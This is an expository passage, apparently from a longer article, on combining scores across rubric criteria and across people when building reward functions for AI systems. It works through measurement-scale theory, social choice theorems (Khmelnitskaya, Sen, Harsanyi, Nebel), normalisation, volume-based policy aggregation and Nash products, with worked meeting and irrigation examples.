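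Calibration doesn't remove errors that the judges share. If they all overrate long answers, their average score for long answers will be too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect this from the scores alone, because the same scores would result if long answers really were better. If each of J judges has error variance σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean error is σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J). With ρ at 0.6, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 68 per cent of a single judge's, and no number of judges can bring it below 60 per cent. Training on the scores makes the problem worse, because a system that searches many answers for the highest score tends to find those that the judges overrate most.

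Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat a rubric like a school test. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and an answer of quality z satisfies it with probability Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the z that best explains the pattern of passes and failures, given a prior distribution of quality, so two answers that satisfy the same number of criteria can get different rewards. In one training run per method with a 4-billion-parameter model, this reward raised the average share of satisfied criteria on four datasets by 1.7 percentage points compared with ordinary rubric points.

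Yazdani and colleagues' method gives little weight to criteria that poorly separate good answers from bad ones, which is how Fan and colleagues' results suggest noise should be handled. But it assumes that all the criteria are signs of one underlying quality. If Φ is replaced by the logistic curve, the method ranks answers by the sum of the discriminations of the criteria they satisfy. "Tells the user to call an ambulance" may have a low discrimination because otherwise excellent answers often leave it out. It would then add less to an answer's score than a criterion about layout that closely tracks overall quality. Yazdani and colleagues are clear that rubric points specify how much a criterion should count, while their method measures how much it reveals about the underlying quality. These amounts can differ when the criteria are separate goods.

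Another approach, GDPO, standardises the scores for each criterion across the group of answers to a prompt before weighting them, just as GRPO standardises the whole reward. This removes differences in units between criteria, but it also discards the size of the differences between answers' scores. Suppose there are two answers, one scoring 0.60 for correctness and 0.98 for format, and the other scoring 0.40 and 1.00. After standardising, the first has +1 and −1, and the second has −1 and +1. With equal weights they tie, although the difference in correctness is ten times the difference in format.

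In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) respond by multiplying each criterion's weight by its headroom, the share of the possible range that lies above the average score. If the averages in the example are typical of the whole batch, correctness has a headroom of 0.5 and format 0.01. The first answer then gets 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49 and the second −0.49. In mathematical reasoning, this method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons.

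A change of unit does not affect the headroom if the programmer also converts the ends of the range. But headroom measures room for improvement, not importance. A chatbot that avoids dangerous advice 99 per cent of the time has almost no headroom on that criterion, yet the last 1 per cent may matter more than everything else in the rubric. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the model will keep doing well on criteria it has already mastered.

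Turning a judge's scores into a value takes two conversions. The first converts a score into how well the answer satisfies the criterion, and calibration against true labels can establish it. The second converts how well the answer satisfies the criterion into how much that is worth. This requires trade-offs like those the translation client made, which cannot be derived from any amount of data about judges.

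### Khmelnitskaya's theorem

Some criteria may not have interval scales. A designer might measure an answer's reading time in minutes, infer its usefulness from choices between gambles, and have only ordered grades for its courtesy. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) present a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya which seems to imply that no sensible rule can combine these three measures.

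Divide the criteria into two or more groups. Within a group, all criteria have the same type of scale (ordinal, interval or ratio) and may or may not be comparable with one another. Nothing links the scales of different groups. The theorem places five requirements on a rule for ranking options:

- It gives a complete and transitive ranking whatever scores the options have.
- How it ranks two options depends only on their own scores.
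- An option that scores higher on every criterion ranks higher.
- If one option is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change in the scores.
- The ranking survives every admissible change of the scales, made separately for each group.

Khmelnitskaya shows that under any such rule, a single group of criteria determines the whole ranking, and the other criteria don't even break ties. If the criteria within that group are not comparable either, a single criterion determines the ranking.

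A case with two criteria, each in its own group, shows why. Suppose one option scores 1 on the first criterion and −1 on the second, written (1, −1), and another scores 0 on both, written (0, 0). All the scale types allow us to multiply each criterion's scores by any positive number, which can change (1, −1) to (0.001, −1,000) but doesn't change (0, 0). So if (1, −1) is better than (0, 0), then so is (0.001, −1,000), and so is every other option with a gain on the first criterion and a loss on the second, however small the gain. As the gain shrinks to zero, the fourth requirement implies that (0, −1,000) is at least as good as (0, 0), so a loss of 1,000 on the second criterion makes no difference. If (1, −1) is worse than (0, 0), the same reasoning makes the first criterion irrelevant. The two options can't be equally good, because (2, −0.5) would then also be as good as (0, 0), and therefore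 only as good as (1, −1), although it scores higher on both criteria.

The geometric mean of two ratio scales is an exception to the theorem only because it is restricted to positive scores, whereas the theorem requires the rule to cover all scores.

One of several responses Hedden and Nebel consider is to give up the fourth requirement, continuity. The designer could then give one criterion strict priority and use the others to break ties, or alternate between groups in a more elaborate order. But giving up continuity avoids only the last step of the argument above. Either a gain of 0.001 on the first criterion still outweighs a loss of 1,000 on the second, or no gain on the first makes up for any loss on the second. Hedden and Nebel find this too extreme for most purposes.

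Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to deny that the rule must cover every combination of scores. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that an option's descriptive features fix how good it is in each respect, so other scores for the same option are impossible. Hedden and Nebel reply that we may not know the true scores, and that a version of the theorem holds for a single set of scores if the options are varied enough. Hurley's proposal would help a designer even less, since a reward function has to handle whatever scores the judge returns.

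The weights could also depend on something other than the scores. The philosopher Michael Morreau suggests that simplicity may matter more in judging theories in physics than in ecology. Similarly, courtesy may matter more in a reply to a bereaved user than in a reply about code. Hedden and Nebel suspect that such shifts indicate that the listed criteria are not yet the fundamental ones. In the courtesy example, the fundamental criterion may be the distress that a reply causes or avoids, which depends much more on courtesy when the user is bereaved than when the user is asking about code.

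Hedden and Nebel have less hope for four other replies. A rule could rank one option above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion, and leave other pairs unranked, but an optimiser would still have to choose between the unranked options. A rule could pick a winner without ranking the other options, but Hedden and Nebel suspect that a similar theorem applies to such rules. A designer could object that more of a criterion is sometimes worse, as with length, but could then measure closeness to the ideal length. Finally, a designer could claim that the criteria are comparable, but Hedden and Nebel call it nonsensical to compare how much someone knows with how much pleasure they feel.

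They prefer to reject the last requirement, which treats real changes like changes of unit, and to allow constants with units, as Nebel does for well-being. For example, they choose a particular set of numbers for the ordinal criterion, a reference difference for the interval criterion and a reference amount for the ratio criterion. Their rule divides the interval and ratio quantities by their references and adds the results to the ordinal criterion's numbers. The ranking doesn't depend on the units, and no single criterion determines it.

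This shows that the theorem doesn't rule out combining such criteria. But the reference quantities are exchange rates, so the rule compares the criteria in the way Hedden and Nebel thought nonsensical, although it compares what improvements are worth overall rather than knowledge with pleasure as such. People make that kind of comparison whenever they accept a slower translation to get fewer errors.

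The amount of evidence a criterion requires depends on its scale type. An interval or ratio criterion needs one exchange rate if value rises in proportion to the measured quantity. An ordinal criterion with four grades needs three, one for each step between grades. A pass-or-fail criterion has only one step, so it needs one exchange rate. This is an advantage of rubrics made up of yes-or-no questions, provided that the value of satisfying one criterion doesn't depend on which others an answer satisfies.

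## Adding values across people

A designer can find the exchange rate between accuracy and clarity by asking one person which trades are worth making. Adding up several people's utilities requires an exchange rate between one person's units and another's, but people's choices about their own outcomes don't provide one.

Suppose an assistant picks the time of a weekly meeting between Ana and Ben. The assistant's designer has inferred each person's utilities from their choices between gambles.

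| Time | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ana's utilities doubled | Sum with Ben's utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 13:00 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| 17:00 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Doubling Ana's utilities is an admissible change, because she still ranks the times in the same order and accepts the same gambles. But it changes the time with the highest sum from 13:00 to 9:00, her favourite, and doubling Ben's instead changes it to 17:00, his favourite.

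More data on how people behave would not settle how to scale their reward functions before adding them. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies people who share an environment but have different reward functions. Doubling one person's reward function leaves that person's best policy unchanged, so even a perfect record of that policy could not distinguish the original function from the doubled one. Yet the doubling can change which policy maximises the sum across people.

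### Levels of comparability

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that the rankings contained too little information. He let the rule use people's utilities, and classified cases according to which comparisons between people are meaningful. The last column of the table previews the theorems below, which add further conditions.

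| What people's scales share | Admissible changes | A claim that survives | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each person's u becomes aᵢu + bᵢ | Ana gains twice as much from moving 17:00 to 13:00 as from moving 13:00 to 9:00 | One person's ranking decides |
| Levels only | One increasing relabelling for everyone | Ana at 17:00 is worse off than Ben at 13:00 | The worst-off person, or whoever holds some other fixed rank, decides |
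| Unit only | Each person's u becomes au + bᵢ | Moving from 9:00 to 13:00 gives Ben 1.5 times what it costs Ana | Sums, with or without weights |
| Unit and zero (full comparability) | Everyone's u becomes au + b | Both of the last two claims | Sums, rules that favour the worst off, and mixtures of the two |

Two people's value scales that share only a unit are like two countries' calendars that have years of the same length but count them from different events. We can compare how long a king of each country reigned, but we can't tell which king reigned first.

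Shilov and colleagues give a traffic example in which the difference matters. Forty long-distance and forty short-distance commuters share the last stretch of a journey, where a planner assigns them to a fast road or a slow one. If the planner can compare only gains and losses, either group can take the slow road, because the total delay is the same. If the planner can also compare levels, the long-distance commuters' earlier delay is a reason to give them the fast road.

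### What the theorems allow

The theorems start from three conditions. The rule must rank the options whatever utilities people have. Its ranking of two options must depend only on people's utilities in those two, a condition called independence. And it must rank two options as equally good if each person is equally well off in both. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) explains that with at least three options, a rule that meets these conditions amounts to a single ranking of lists of utilities, such as (4, 3) for Ana and Ben at 13:00.

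Different theorems then add different conditions from this list:

- Weak Pareto: if everyone has more utility in one list than in another, it is better.
- Strong Pareto: if someone has more and nobody has less, it is better.
- Anonymity: swapping people's utilities makes a list neither better nor worse.
- Continuity: a small enough change in utilities never reverses a strict ranking.
- Separability: people who have the same utility in both lists don't affect how the lists rank.
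- Minimal equity: in at least one case, lowering a better-off person and raising a worse-off one, without reversing their order, doesn't make things worse.

If people's utility scales have nothing in common, weak Pareto and continuity leave only dictatorship, meaning that one person's utilities determine the whole ranking. This is true even if each person's utilities form an interval scale rather than just an order. A comparison of two options uses only two numbers from each person, and changing that person's unit and zero can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. The rule therefore can't distinguish a large gain from a small one. No rule satisfies both weak Pareto and anonymity, even without continuity.

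When people's values share a common unit, weak Pareto and anonymity leave only one rule, the plain sum. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) gives a short proof that goes back to the mathematician John Milnor. The meeting example shows how the proof works.

Suppose we take half a unit from each person at 13:00. This changes (4, 3) to (3.5, 2.5), which has the same sum as (6, 0), the list for 9:00. By anonymity, we can sort both lists in increasing order, as (2.5, 3.5) and (0, 6). Since each position has its own arbitrary zero, we can subtract 3.5 from the second number in both lists, which gives (2.5, 0) and (0, 2.5). These differ only by a swap, so they are equally good. So 9:00 is exactly as good as 13:00 with half a unit taken from each person, and by weak Pareto 13:00 is better than 9:00. With more people, we repeat the sorting and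 subtracting.

Without anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity give a weighted sum. The weights can't be negative or all zero, but some can be zero.

Suppose levels of value can be compared across people. Then the only rules that satisfy weak Pareto, anonymity and continuity are those that depend only on the person at a fixed rank, such as the worst-off, the second worst-off or the best-off. With three or more people, leximin is the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity. To rank two lists of people's values, leximin compares the worst-off person in each, then the next worst-off if those are tied, and so on.

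Under **full comparability**, with three or more people, the conditions that gave leximin also allow rules that follow the sum whenever two sums differ. Replacing minimal equity with continuity leaves only the sum. These results depend heavily on separability, which one can doubt. Whether Ana should give something up for Ben may depend on whether Cleo, whom the choice doesn't affect, is worse off than both.

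Without separability, many more rules are possible. Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that each is the mean utility plus a term that depends on how far each person's utility is from the mean. This term doubles when those distances double. One example is a blend of the mean and the lowest utility. If each counts for half, 13:00 scores 3.25 and both other times score 1.5.

If everyone's utility scale also has the same real zero, a rule can add powers of utility. For example, adding square roots gives extra weight to gains for people with little utility.

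Nebel objects that these results all treat a real change in everyone's well-being like a change of unit, so they need not apply to a rule that includes a constant with a unit.

### Correcting a summary for engineers

Shilov and colleagues summarise the theorems for people who design control systems, using costs instead of utilities. They state that no rule satisfies weak Pareto and independence when people's scales are not comparable. But ranking all outcomes by Ana's cost alone satisfies both, and changing anyone's unit or zero does not affect the ranking. The classical result is that every rule satisfying both conditions is a dictatorship like this one. To exclude every rule, one must also require anonymity or explicitly forbid dictators. Engineers still have good reason to avoid dictatorship, and Shilov and colleagues suggest weakening independence and multiplying people's improvements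 over a benchmark.

When levels can be compared across people, the paper's summary gives one rule, which minimises the loss to the worst-off person. A footnote adds that this needs a mild equity argument. Minimal equity isn't enough, because it excludes only the rule that depends only on the best-off person. With three people, it still allows the rule that depends only on the middle one.

The economist Peter Hammond proposed a stronger condition that does exclude the middle-person rule. It requires that narrowing the gap between two people never makes things worse, however much the better-off person loses and however little the other gains. Changing (0, 5, 10) to (1, 3, 10) therefore can't make things worse, but the middle-person rule ranks (1, 3, 10) lower. d'Aspremont and Gevers call the unlimited ratio of loss to gain controversial, so this equity argument is not a mild one.

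When people share a unit, weak Pareto allows weights of zero, so dictatorship is still possible. The summary's claim that everyone gets a positive weight in this case requires a stronger condition, such as strong Pareto.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a weighted sum without assuming any comparisons between people. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences among gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
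- The social ranking of gambles satisfies them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, they are socially equally good.

The social ranking then has a utility function of the form

W = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ + constant.

The proof starts from the list of expected utilities that each gamble gives, one for each person. By the third assumption, W depends only on this list. When two gambles are mixed, the mixture's list is a weighted average of their lists, and its value of W is the average of their values of W with the same weights. Only a linear function plus a constant has this property, as in the proof that all prompts must share a scaling factor.

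The theorem doesn't provide a common unit. If someone doubles Ana's utilities, halving her weight λ₁ gives the same social ranking. Finding the weights requires already knowing the social ranking. For example, someone who judges 9:00 and 13:00 equally good for the pair gives Ana 1.5 times Ben's weight, because 6λ₁ must equal 4λ₁ + 3λ₂. d'Aspremont and Gevers agree with Sen that Harsanyi's result represents a given social ranking and doesn't single out a utilitarian rule. They call choosing comparable utilities "a momentous and thorny task" on which Harsanyi's model gives no guidance.

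Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that the sum need not be a sum of well-being. Expected utility represents a person's preferences among gambles, but so does its square if all the utilities are positive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms alone therefore give no reason to think that the utility function measures how well off the person is.

The traveller with the cancelled flight had utilities of 1 for the flight, 0.7 for the train and 0 for the two-day wait, but judged the strengths of preference to be 1, 0.49 and 0. Suppose two such travellers can either both take the train, or one can fly while the other waits. Both taking the train gives a higher total utility, 1.4 against 1, but a lower total strength of preference, 0.98 against 1. If the strengths measure well-being, maximising the sum of utilities gives up some total well-being for a more equal distribution.

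The philosopher John Broome answers that each person's good is an arithmetic quantity, and that the total of people's utilities can measure the total of their good. His answer is strongest if amounts of good have no meaning apart from how people weigh them, because gambles are a central case of weighing. Well-being would then have no separate scale that utilities could fail to measure. But the traveller's judgments of strength look like evidence of such a scale, and one would need a reason to disregard them.

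Another defence compares a person facing a gamble to a society. The person imagines one future self for each possible outcome and weighs these selves' interests against each other. On this view, which Harsanyi shared, dislike of risk and dislike of inequality are the same attitude, so the extra weight on equality in the train example is not a distortion.

Another reply is that it doesn't matter what the sum measures. Nebel grants this for someone who already has the utilities and knows how they determine the right ranking, but it may matter to someone who still has to choose the weights. The objection therefore succeeds against a designer's describing the sum as total well-being, but not against using it to rank policies.

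The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second assumption, about social gambles. Suppose there are three policies for giving two twins goods worth 1 unit each. The first always gives one good to the same twin. The second tosses a coin to decide which twin gets it. The third tosses a coin to decide whether both twins get one or neither does. All three have an expected sum of 1, yet many people prefer the second policy to the first, and prefer the third to both because it always leaves the twins equal. A designer who agrees must reject the expected sum, even if the twins' utilities share a unit and a zero.

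### When the number of people varies

Even with a common unit, comparing totals requires a real zero if the options contain different numbers of people. Moving the zero can reverse the ranking, as it can with the robot's routes of different lengths.

Averages avoid the reversal but have another drawback. Nebel reports that if people share only an interval scale, the standard invariance condition and some modest assumptions imply that adding people is good exactly when they are better off than the average. If everyone's life is terrible, adding slightly less terrible lives would then be an improvement. Most people would reject this conclusion, but doing so requires a level below which a life counts as bad.

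Arrow once said of people's utilities, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel assumes that there is. The objects to measure are lives, each consisting of a person and a history in which that person exists. Two histories can be joined as successive epochs of a longer history, and Nebel derives a zero from this operation.

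We can join Ana's life in one history to Ben's in another by finding a third person, Cleo, whose life is as good as Ana's in one history and as good as Ben's in another. The joined life is Cleo's life in those two histories together. If lives satisfy the axioms for joining, well-being can be measured on a ratio scale that holds across people, and a life has zero well-being if joining it to another life makes that life no better or worse.

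Nebel then requires the social ranking of histories to satisfy the same axioms. Together with weak Pareto, anonymity within each fixed population and a version of independence, this yields classical utilitarianism, the rule that greater total well-being is better regardless of the number of people. It also follows that adding a person with zero well-being makes a history neither better nor worse.

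Even when each person's scale has a real zero, a common unit is still needed. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a ratio scale but their units are unrelated. By anonymity, (2, 0) is as good as (0, 2), and by strong Pareto, (0, 2) is better than (0, 1), so (2, 0) is better than (0, 1). Halving Ana's numbers and doubling Ben's changes (2, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 2). Because the units are unrelated, the ranking should stay the same, but the same reasoning now makes (0, 2) better. Nebel proves in general that no rule satisfies all these conditions.

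The derived zero depends on strong assumptions. For any number of people, there must be some possible life as good as all their lives joined together. The social axioms also imply that what happened in an earlier epoch can affect how two futures compare only through its effects on people.

Nebel also considers joining whole lives by asking which set of lives one would prefer to live one after another. This avoids adding up the parts of a single life, but it implies that repeating a good life always makes the sequence better. Someone can reasonably think their life is good without wanting to live it again and again.

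### Evidence for a common unit

The most direct solution for a designer is to find evidence of how people's units compare. Sometimes a public quantity, such as time, can provide it. Shilov and colleagues suggest treating travel delays as fully comparable because everyone has 24 hours in a day. But ten minutes may still matter more to a nurse who is late for a shift than to someone on the way to a park, and converting minutes to money also brings in differences in income.

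A designer can also compare levels across people by asking an observer, for instance, whether it is better to be Ana at 17:00 or Ben at 9:00. To compare gains and losses, the designer can ask about gambles over whose situation the observer will be in. If an observer with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben would be indifferent between 9:00 and 13:00, Ana's loss equals Ben's gain, so 2 of her units equal 3 of his. If observers disagree, the designer has to say whose answers count. Nebel thinks some people are clearly better off than others, even though such facts can be hard to discover.

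The usual training data can't supply the unit. Halpern and colleagues explain that comparisons pooled from many people generally don't reveal which response has the highest average value, even for a single prompt with two responses. Suppose one person in ten values the first response 10 units more, while the other nine value the second 0.22 units more. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the votes split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. But the first response is better by 0.8 units on average. Two comparisons per person, or the time people take to answer, can reveal more about how strong their preferences are.

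### Equal say through normalisation

A designer without such evidence can set the units by a rule. Range normalisation gives each person's worst option the value 0 and their best option the value 1. Ana's utilities become 1, 0.67 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 0.5 and 1, so 13:00 wins with a total of 1.17, against 1 for each of the other times. Changing anyone's original unit or zero does not affect these totals.

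Economists call the sum of these values relative utilitarianism, and Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms for it. Relative utilitarianism avoids dictatorship by giving up independence, because each person's range depends on all the options. Suppose someone adds 5:00 as a meeting time, with utility 3 for Ana, an early riser, and −18 for Ben. Ben's range grows from 6 to 24, so his values for the original three times become 0.75, 0.875 and 1. Now 9:00 wins, with 1.75 against 1.54 for 13:00. The 5:00 meeting scores only 0.5, but adding it changes the winner because it shrinks the differences between Ben's values for the other times.

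Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options, so it takes account of every option, not just the best and worst. Suppose Ana values one of ten options at 1 and the rest at 0, while Ben values five at 1 and five at 0. Range normalisation counts a gap of 1 equally for both. Their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, so variance normalisation makes Ana's gap count for 3.33 and Ben's for 2. This method gives more weight to someone whose concern is concentrated on a few options. It also depends on how many similar options the designer lists, since adding even an exact copy of an option can change the standard deviation, though not the range.

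Neither method provides evidence about well-being. Range normalisation gives Ana's and Ben's whole ranges equal weight even if a 9:00 meeting would slightly annoy Ana but make Ben miss dialysis. The best defence is that everyone affected should have an equal say in the decision, as voters do regardless of how much they care. That is a reasonable principle for choosing the style of a shared assistant, but not for deciding who gets urgent medical help. A designer who adopts it should say so, because a reader who sees utilities between 0 and 1 may take them for measurements. Some guarantees about training methods also assume a normalisation, because the bounds on welfare loss that Halpern and colleagues review require every person's rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

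### Ranking policies by volume

The remaining approach uses only each person's own ranking. In one respect, chatbot training already does this. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that, when people disagree, Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward that can be set freely for each response. The Borda score is a form of the Borda count, in which voters give each candidate a point for every candidate they rank below it. Adding near-copies of one answer changes the pool of alternatives, so it can change the rewards of unrelated answers.

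Applying the Borda count to policies would require each person to rank an enormous number of them. Alamdari and colleagues measure volume instead of counting. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces. Each person's return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so policies equally good for a person lie on a flat slice through the solid. A policy's rank for that person is the share of the solid's volume on the worse side of its slice. Changing the unit or zero of the reward function does not move the slices.

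In the meeting example, a policy is defined by the share of weeks it assigns to each of the three meeting times, and the set of all possible policies forms a triangle. Adding a 5:00 option turns the triangle into a pyramid. The table shows the share of all policies that each person ranks below each fixed time, before and after that addition.

| Time every week | Ana | Ben | Total | Ana, with 5:00 | Ben, with 5:00 | Total, with 5:00 |
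|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| 13:00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.72 |
| 17:00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the 5:00 option, the policy with the highest total always picks 13:00. When 5:00 is added, the best policy never picks it, but picks 9:00 in about a third of the weeks and 13:00 in the rest, for a total of 1.79.

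Alamdari and colleagues also use volumes to define the proportional veto core, which guarantees groups of people veto power in proportion to their size. A group that makes up 60 per cent of the people can veto about 60 per cent of the policies by volume. More exactly, the group blocks a policy if all its members prefer a set of policies whose share of the volume exceeds 40 per cent by some small margin ε. There is always a policy that no group can veto, and a program can find one efficiently. No alternative to such a policy would make everyone better off by more than a small margin. In the Borda version, by contrast, finding the best policy can be computationally hard, though Alamdari and colleagues solve practical cases with integer programming.

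Ana and Ben are each half of the people, so either can block a policy if they prefer clearly more than half of all policies to it. With three times on offer, Ben can block always meeting at 9:00, since he prefers every other policy. Once 5:00 is added, he prefers only 36 per cent of policies to always meeting at 9:00 and can no longer block it, in effect because he has used up his veto on meetings at 5:00.

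Alamdari and colleagues' experiments support another criterion, quantile fairness, which is meant to pick a policy that ranks high in every person's own ordering. It uses the same volumes, so it also depends on which policies are available.

The result also depends on how a programmer lists the actions. If the program treats 17:00 in two identical rooms as two actions, policies that often pick 17:00 take up more of the volume. The policy with the highest Borda total then picks 17:00 one week in thirteen, although nobody's preferences or real choices have changed. A designer who ranks policies by volume therefore needs to justify which actions are on the list and which count as different, even though the ranking doesn't require an exchange rate between people.

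## Multiplying values

Multiplying values requires no exchange rate between people or criteria, but every factor must have a real zero, as the example of the two raters showed. Suppose one option scores 2 and 8 on two criteria, and another scores 4 and 5. The products are 16 and 20, and changing the units of either criterion can't reverse their order. But adding 10 to both options' scores on the first criterion changes the products to 96 and 70, so the first option now ranks higher.

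A product still trades one criterion against the other, at a rate that depends on how far each score is from zero. A 1 per cent rise in the first score makes up for a 1 per cent fall in the second, so one point on the first criterion is worth 1.25 points on the second near (4, 5), but only 0.36 points near (14, 5). The positions of the zeros determine the exchange rate, so the designer doesn't have to supply one.

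Putting a weight in front of a factor doesn't affect the ranking, since it multiplies every option's product by the same number. To make a criterion count for more, a designer has to raise its score to a power. If we square the second score, (2, 8) gets 2 × 64 = 128 and (4, 5) gets 4 × 25 = 100. A 1 per cent change in the second score then counts as much as a 2 per cent change in the first.

A product has few alternatives when the units are unrelated. According to Roberts's *Measurement of Pollution*, Luce proved in 1964 that if the inputs are positive numbers on independent ratio scales, a continuous formula whose result is also on a ratio scale must be a constant times a product of powers, such as aᶜbᵈ. If we also require that equal inputs give back the same number and that swapping inputs doesn't change the result, only the geometric mean remains. When the inputs are on interval scales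 with a common unit and separate zeros, the same two requirements leave only the arithmetic mean.

Roberts illustrates the difference with data comparing three computer systems on five benchmarks. To put the benchmarks on one scale, we can divide every score by the score of a reference system and then average the results.

| System | Arithmetic mean, relative to R | Arithmetic mean, relative to M |
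|---|---|---|
| R | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| M | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Z | 1.07 | 1.08 |

By arithmetic mean, Z ranks first when R is the reference, but R ranks first when M is the reference. R's geometric mean is 17 per cent higher than M's with either reference, because changing the reference only changes the unit of each benchmark. The same problem with the arithmetic mean arises when someone averages a chatbot's benchmark scores relative to an older model's.

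### Zero and negative factors

If one factor is zero, the product is zero whatever the others are. The options (0, 1,000) and (0, 0) tie, and (0.1, 0.1) beats both. Multiplying is right when a zero on one criterion makes the others worthless. A translation that nobody can understand has no value, however quickly it arrives. But a correct but rude medical answer is still worth having, so a courtesy score that starts at zero for "very rude" shouldn't be a factor in a product. Multiplying by such a score would also hinder training, since a chatbot whose answers were all very rude would get the same reward whether or not they were accurate.

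Scores near zero have to be precise. An error of 0.01 changes a factor of 5 by 0.2 per cent, but a factor of 0.02 by 50 per cent.

Negative factors can make the product rank a worse option above a better one. The option (−2, −8) has a product of 16 and beats (3, 5), which has 15. If the first score is −1, raising the second from 5 to 8 lowers the product from −5 to −8. A designer who multiplies therefore has to know both where each zero lies and that no option will fall below it.

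### Gains from a benchmark

Utilities inferred from gambles have no real zero. The mathematician John Nash supplied one in 1950, in a theory of bargaining, by measuring each person's gain from a benchmark outcome x₀, such as what happens if the parties fail to agree. For two people, the Nash product is

(u₁(x) − u₁(x₀)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(x₀)).

Subtraction cancels each person's zero, and changing either person's unit multiplies all the products by the same number. The ranking therefore stays the same even when people's scales share neither a zero nor a unit.

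Shilov and colleagues apply the product to irrigation, where farmers have different land and crops, and a regulator can't easily compare what water is worth to each of them. Suppose farmer i has water rights cᵢ, receives an amount of water xᵢ, and gains qᵢxᵢ compared with getting no water. The regulator raises each gain to the power of the farmer's rights and maximises

(q₁x₁)^c₁ × (q₂x₂)^c₂ × …

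The q's multiply every allocation's score by the same constant, so they don't affect the ranking. The logarithm of what remains is c₁ log x₁ + c₂ log x₂ + …, and an extra drop of water for farmer i raises this sum in proportion to cᵢ/xᵢ. At the best allocation, moving a drop from one farmer to another gains nothing, so cᵢ/xᵢ is the same for everyone. Each farmer's share of the water therefore equals their share of the rights. With 100 units of water and rights of 1 and 3, the farmers get 25 and 75.

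Many places already divide water this way, and the derivation shows what the rule assumes. The shares would still be 25 and 75 even if the first farmer's crop gained ten times as much from every unit of water. A regulator with good evidence of such a difference who thinks it should count has a reason to reject the product.

The shares also depend on the benchmark. Suppose two farmers have equal rights and gain equally from each unit of water, but the first must spend the equivalent of 20 units on seed. If the benchmark is planting nothing, the product is (x₁ − 20)(100 − x₁), which is highest when the first farmer gets 60 units and the second gets 40. Shilov and colleagues leave such costs out, partly because farmers may not disclose them.

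In the meeting example, Ana's utilities for 9:00, 13:00 and 17:00 were 6, 4 and 0, and Ben's were 0, 3 and 6. If having no meeting is worth 0 to both, the products are 0, 12 and 0, so 13:00 wins. If having no meeting is worth −9 to Ben, his gains become 9, 12 and 15, and the products are 54, 48 and 0, so Ana's favourite, 9:00, wins. The more Ben needs the meeting, the more the product favours Ana. That plausibly predicts how they would bargain, since Ben has more to lose if they fail to agree, but an assistant that serves them both would need another reason to count Ben's need against him.

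For traffic, Shilov and colleagues use the pattern that drivers settle into without any control as a benchmark. A new plan then has to benefit every commuter, because the product is zero if even one gains nothing.

Changing units multiplies the Nash product by a constant, so ratios between its values stay the same. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) use such a ratio to measure how much selfish behaviour reduces welfare. They divide the best possible welfare by the welfare in the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In their example, tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change the equilibrium, but it changes the ratio of sums from 6/4 to 13/8, while the ratio of products stays at 9/4.

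A prisoner's dilemma gives these figures if each player gets 3 when both cooperate and 2 when both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1. The ratio of 9/4 still depends on a convention about exponents. The paper's general formula uses exponents that add up to 1, and with an exponent of ½ for each player the ratio would be 3/2.

### Multiplicative utility

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, developed a form of multiplication that doesn't need a real zero. In *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974), he gave conditions under which a utility over several criteria must be either additive or multiplicative. People can check these conditions by considering trade-offs between two criteria at a time or gambles over a single criterion. Keeney applied the method to a six-criterion problem about developing Mexico City's airport.

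For two criteria, the condition is that preferences between gambles over either criterion don't depend on the level of the other. Let u₁ be the utility of an answer's accuracy and u₂ the utility of its clarity, each running from 0 at a chosen worst level to 1 at a chosen best level. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, shows that the overall utility then has the form

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + kk₁k₂u₁u₂.

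If k isn't zero, multiplying both sides by k and adding 1 turns this into a product:

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂).

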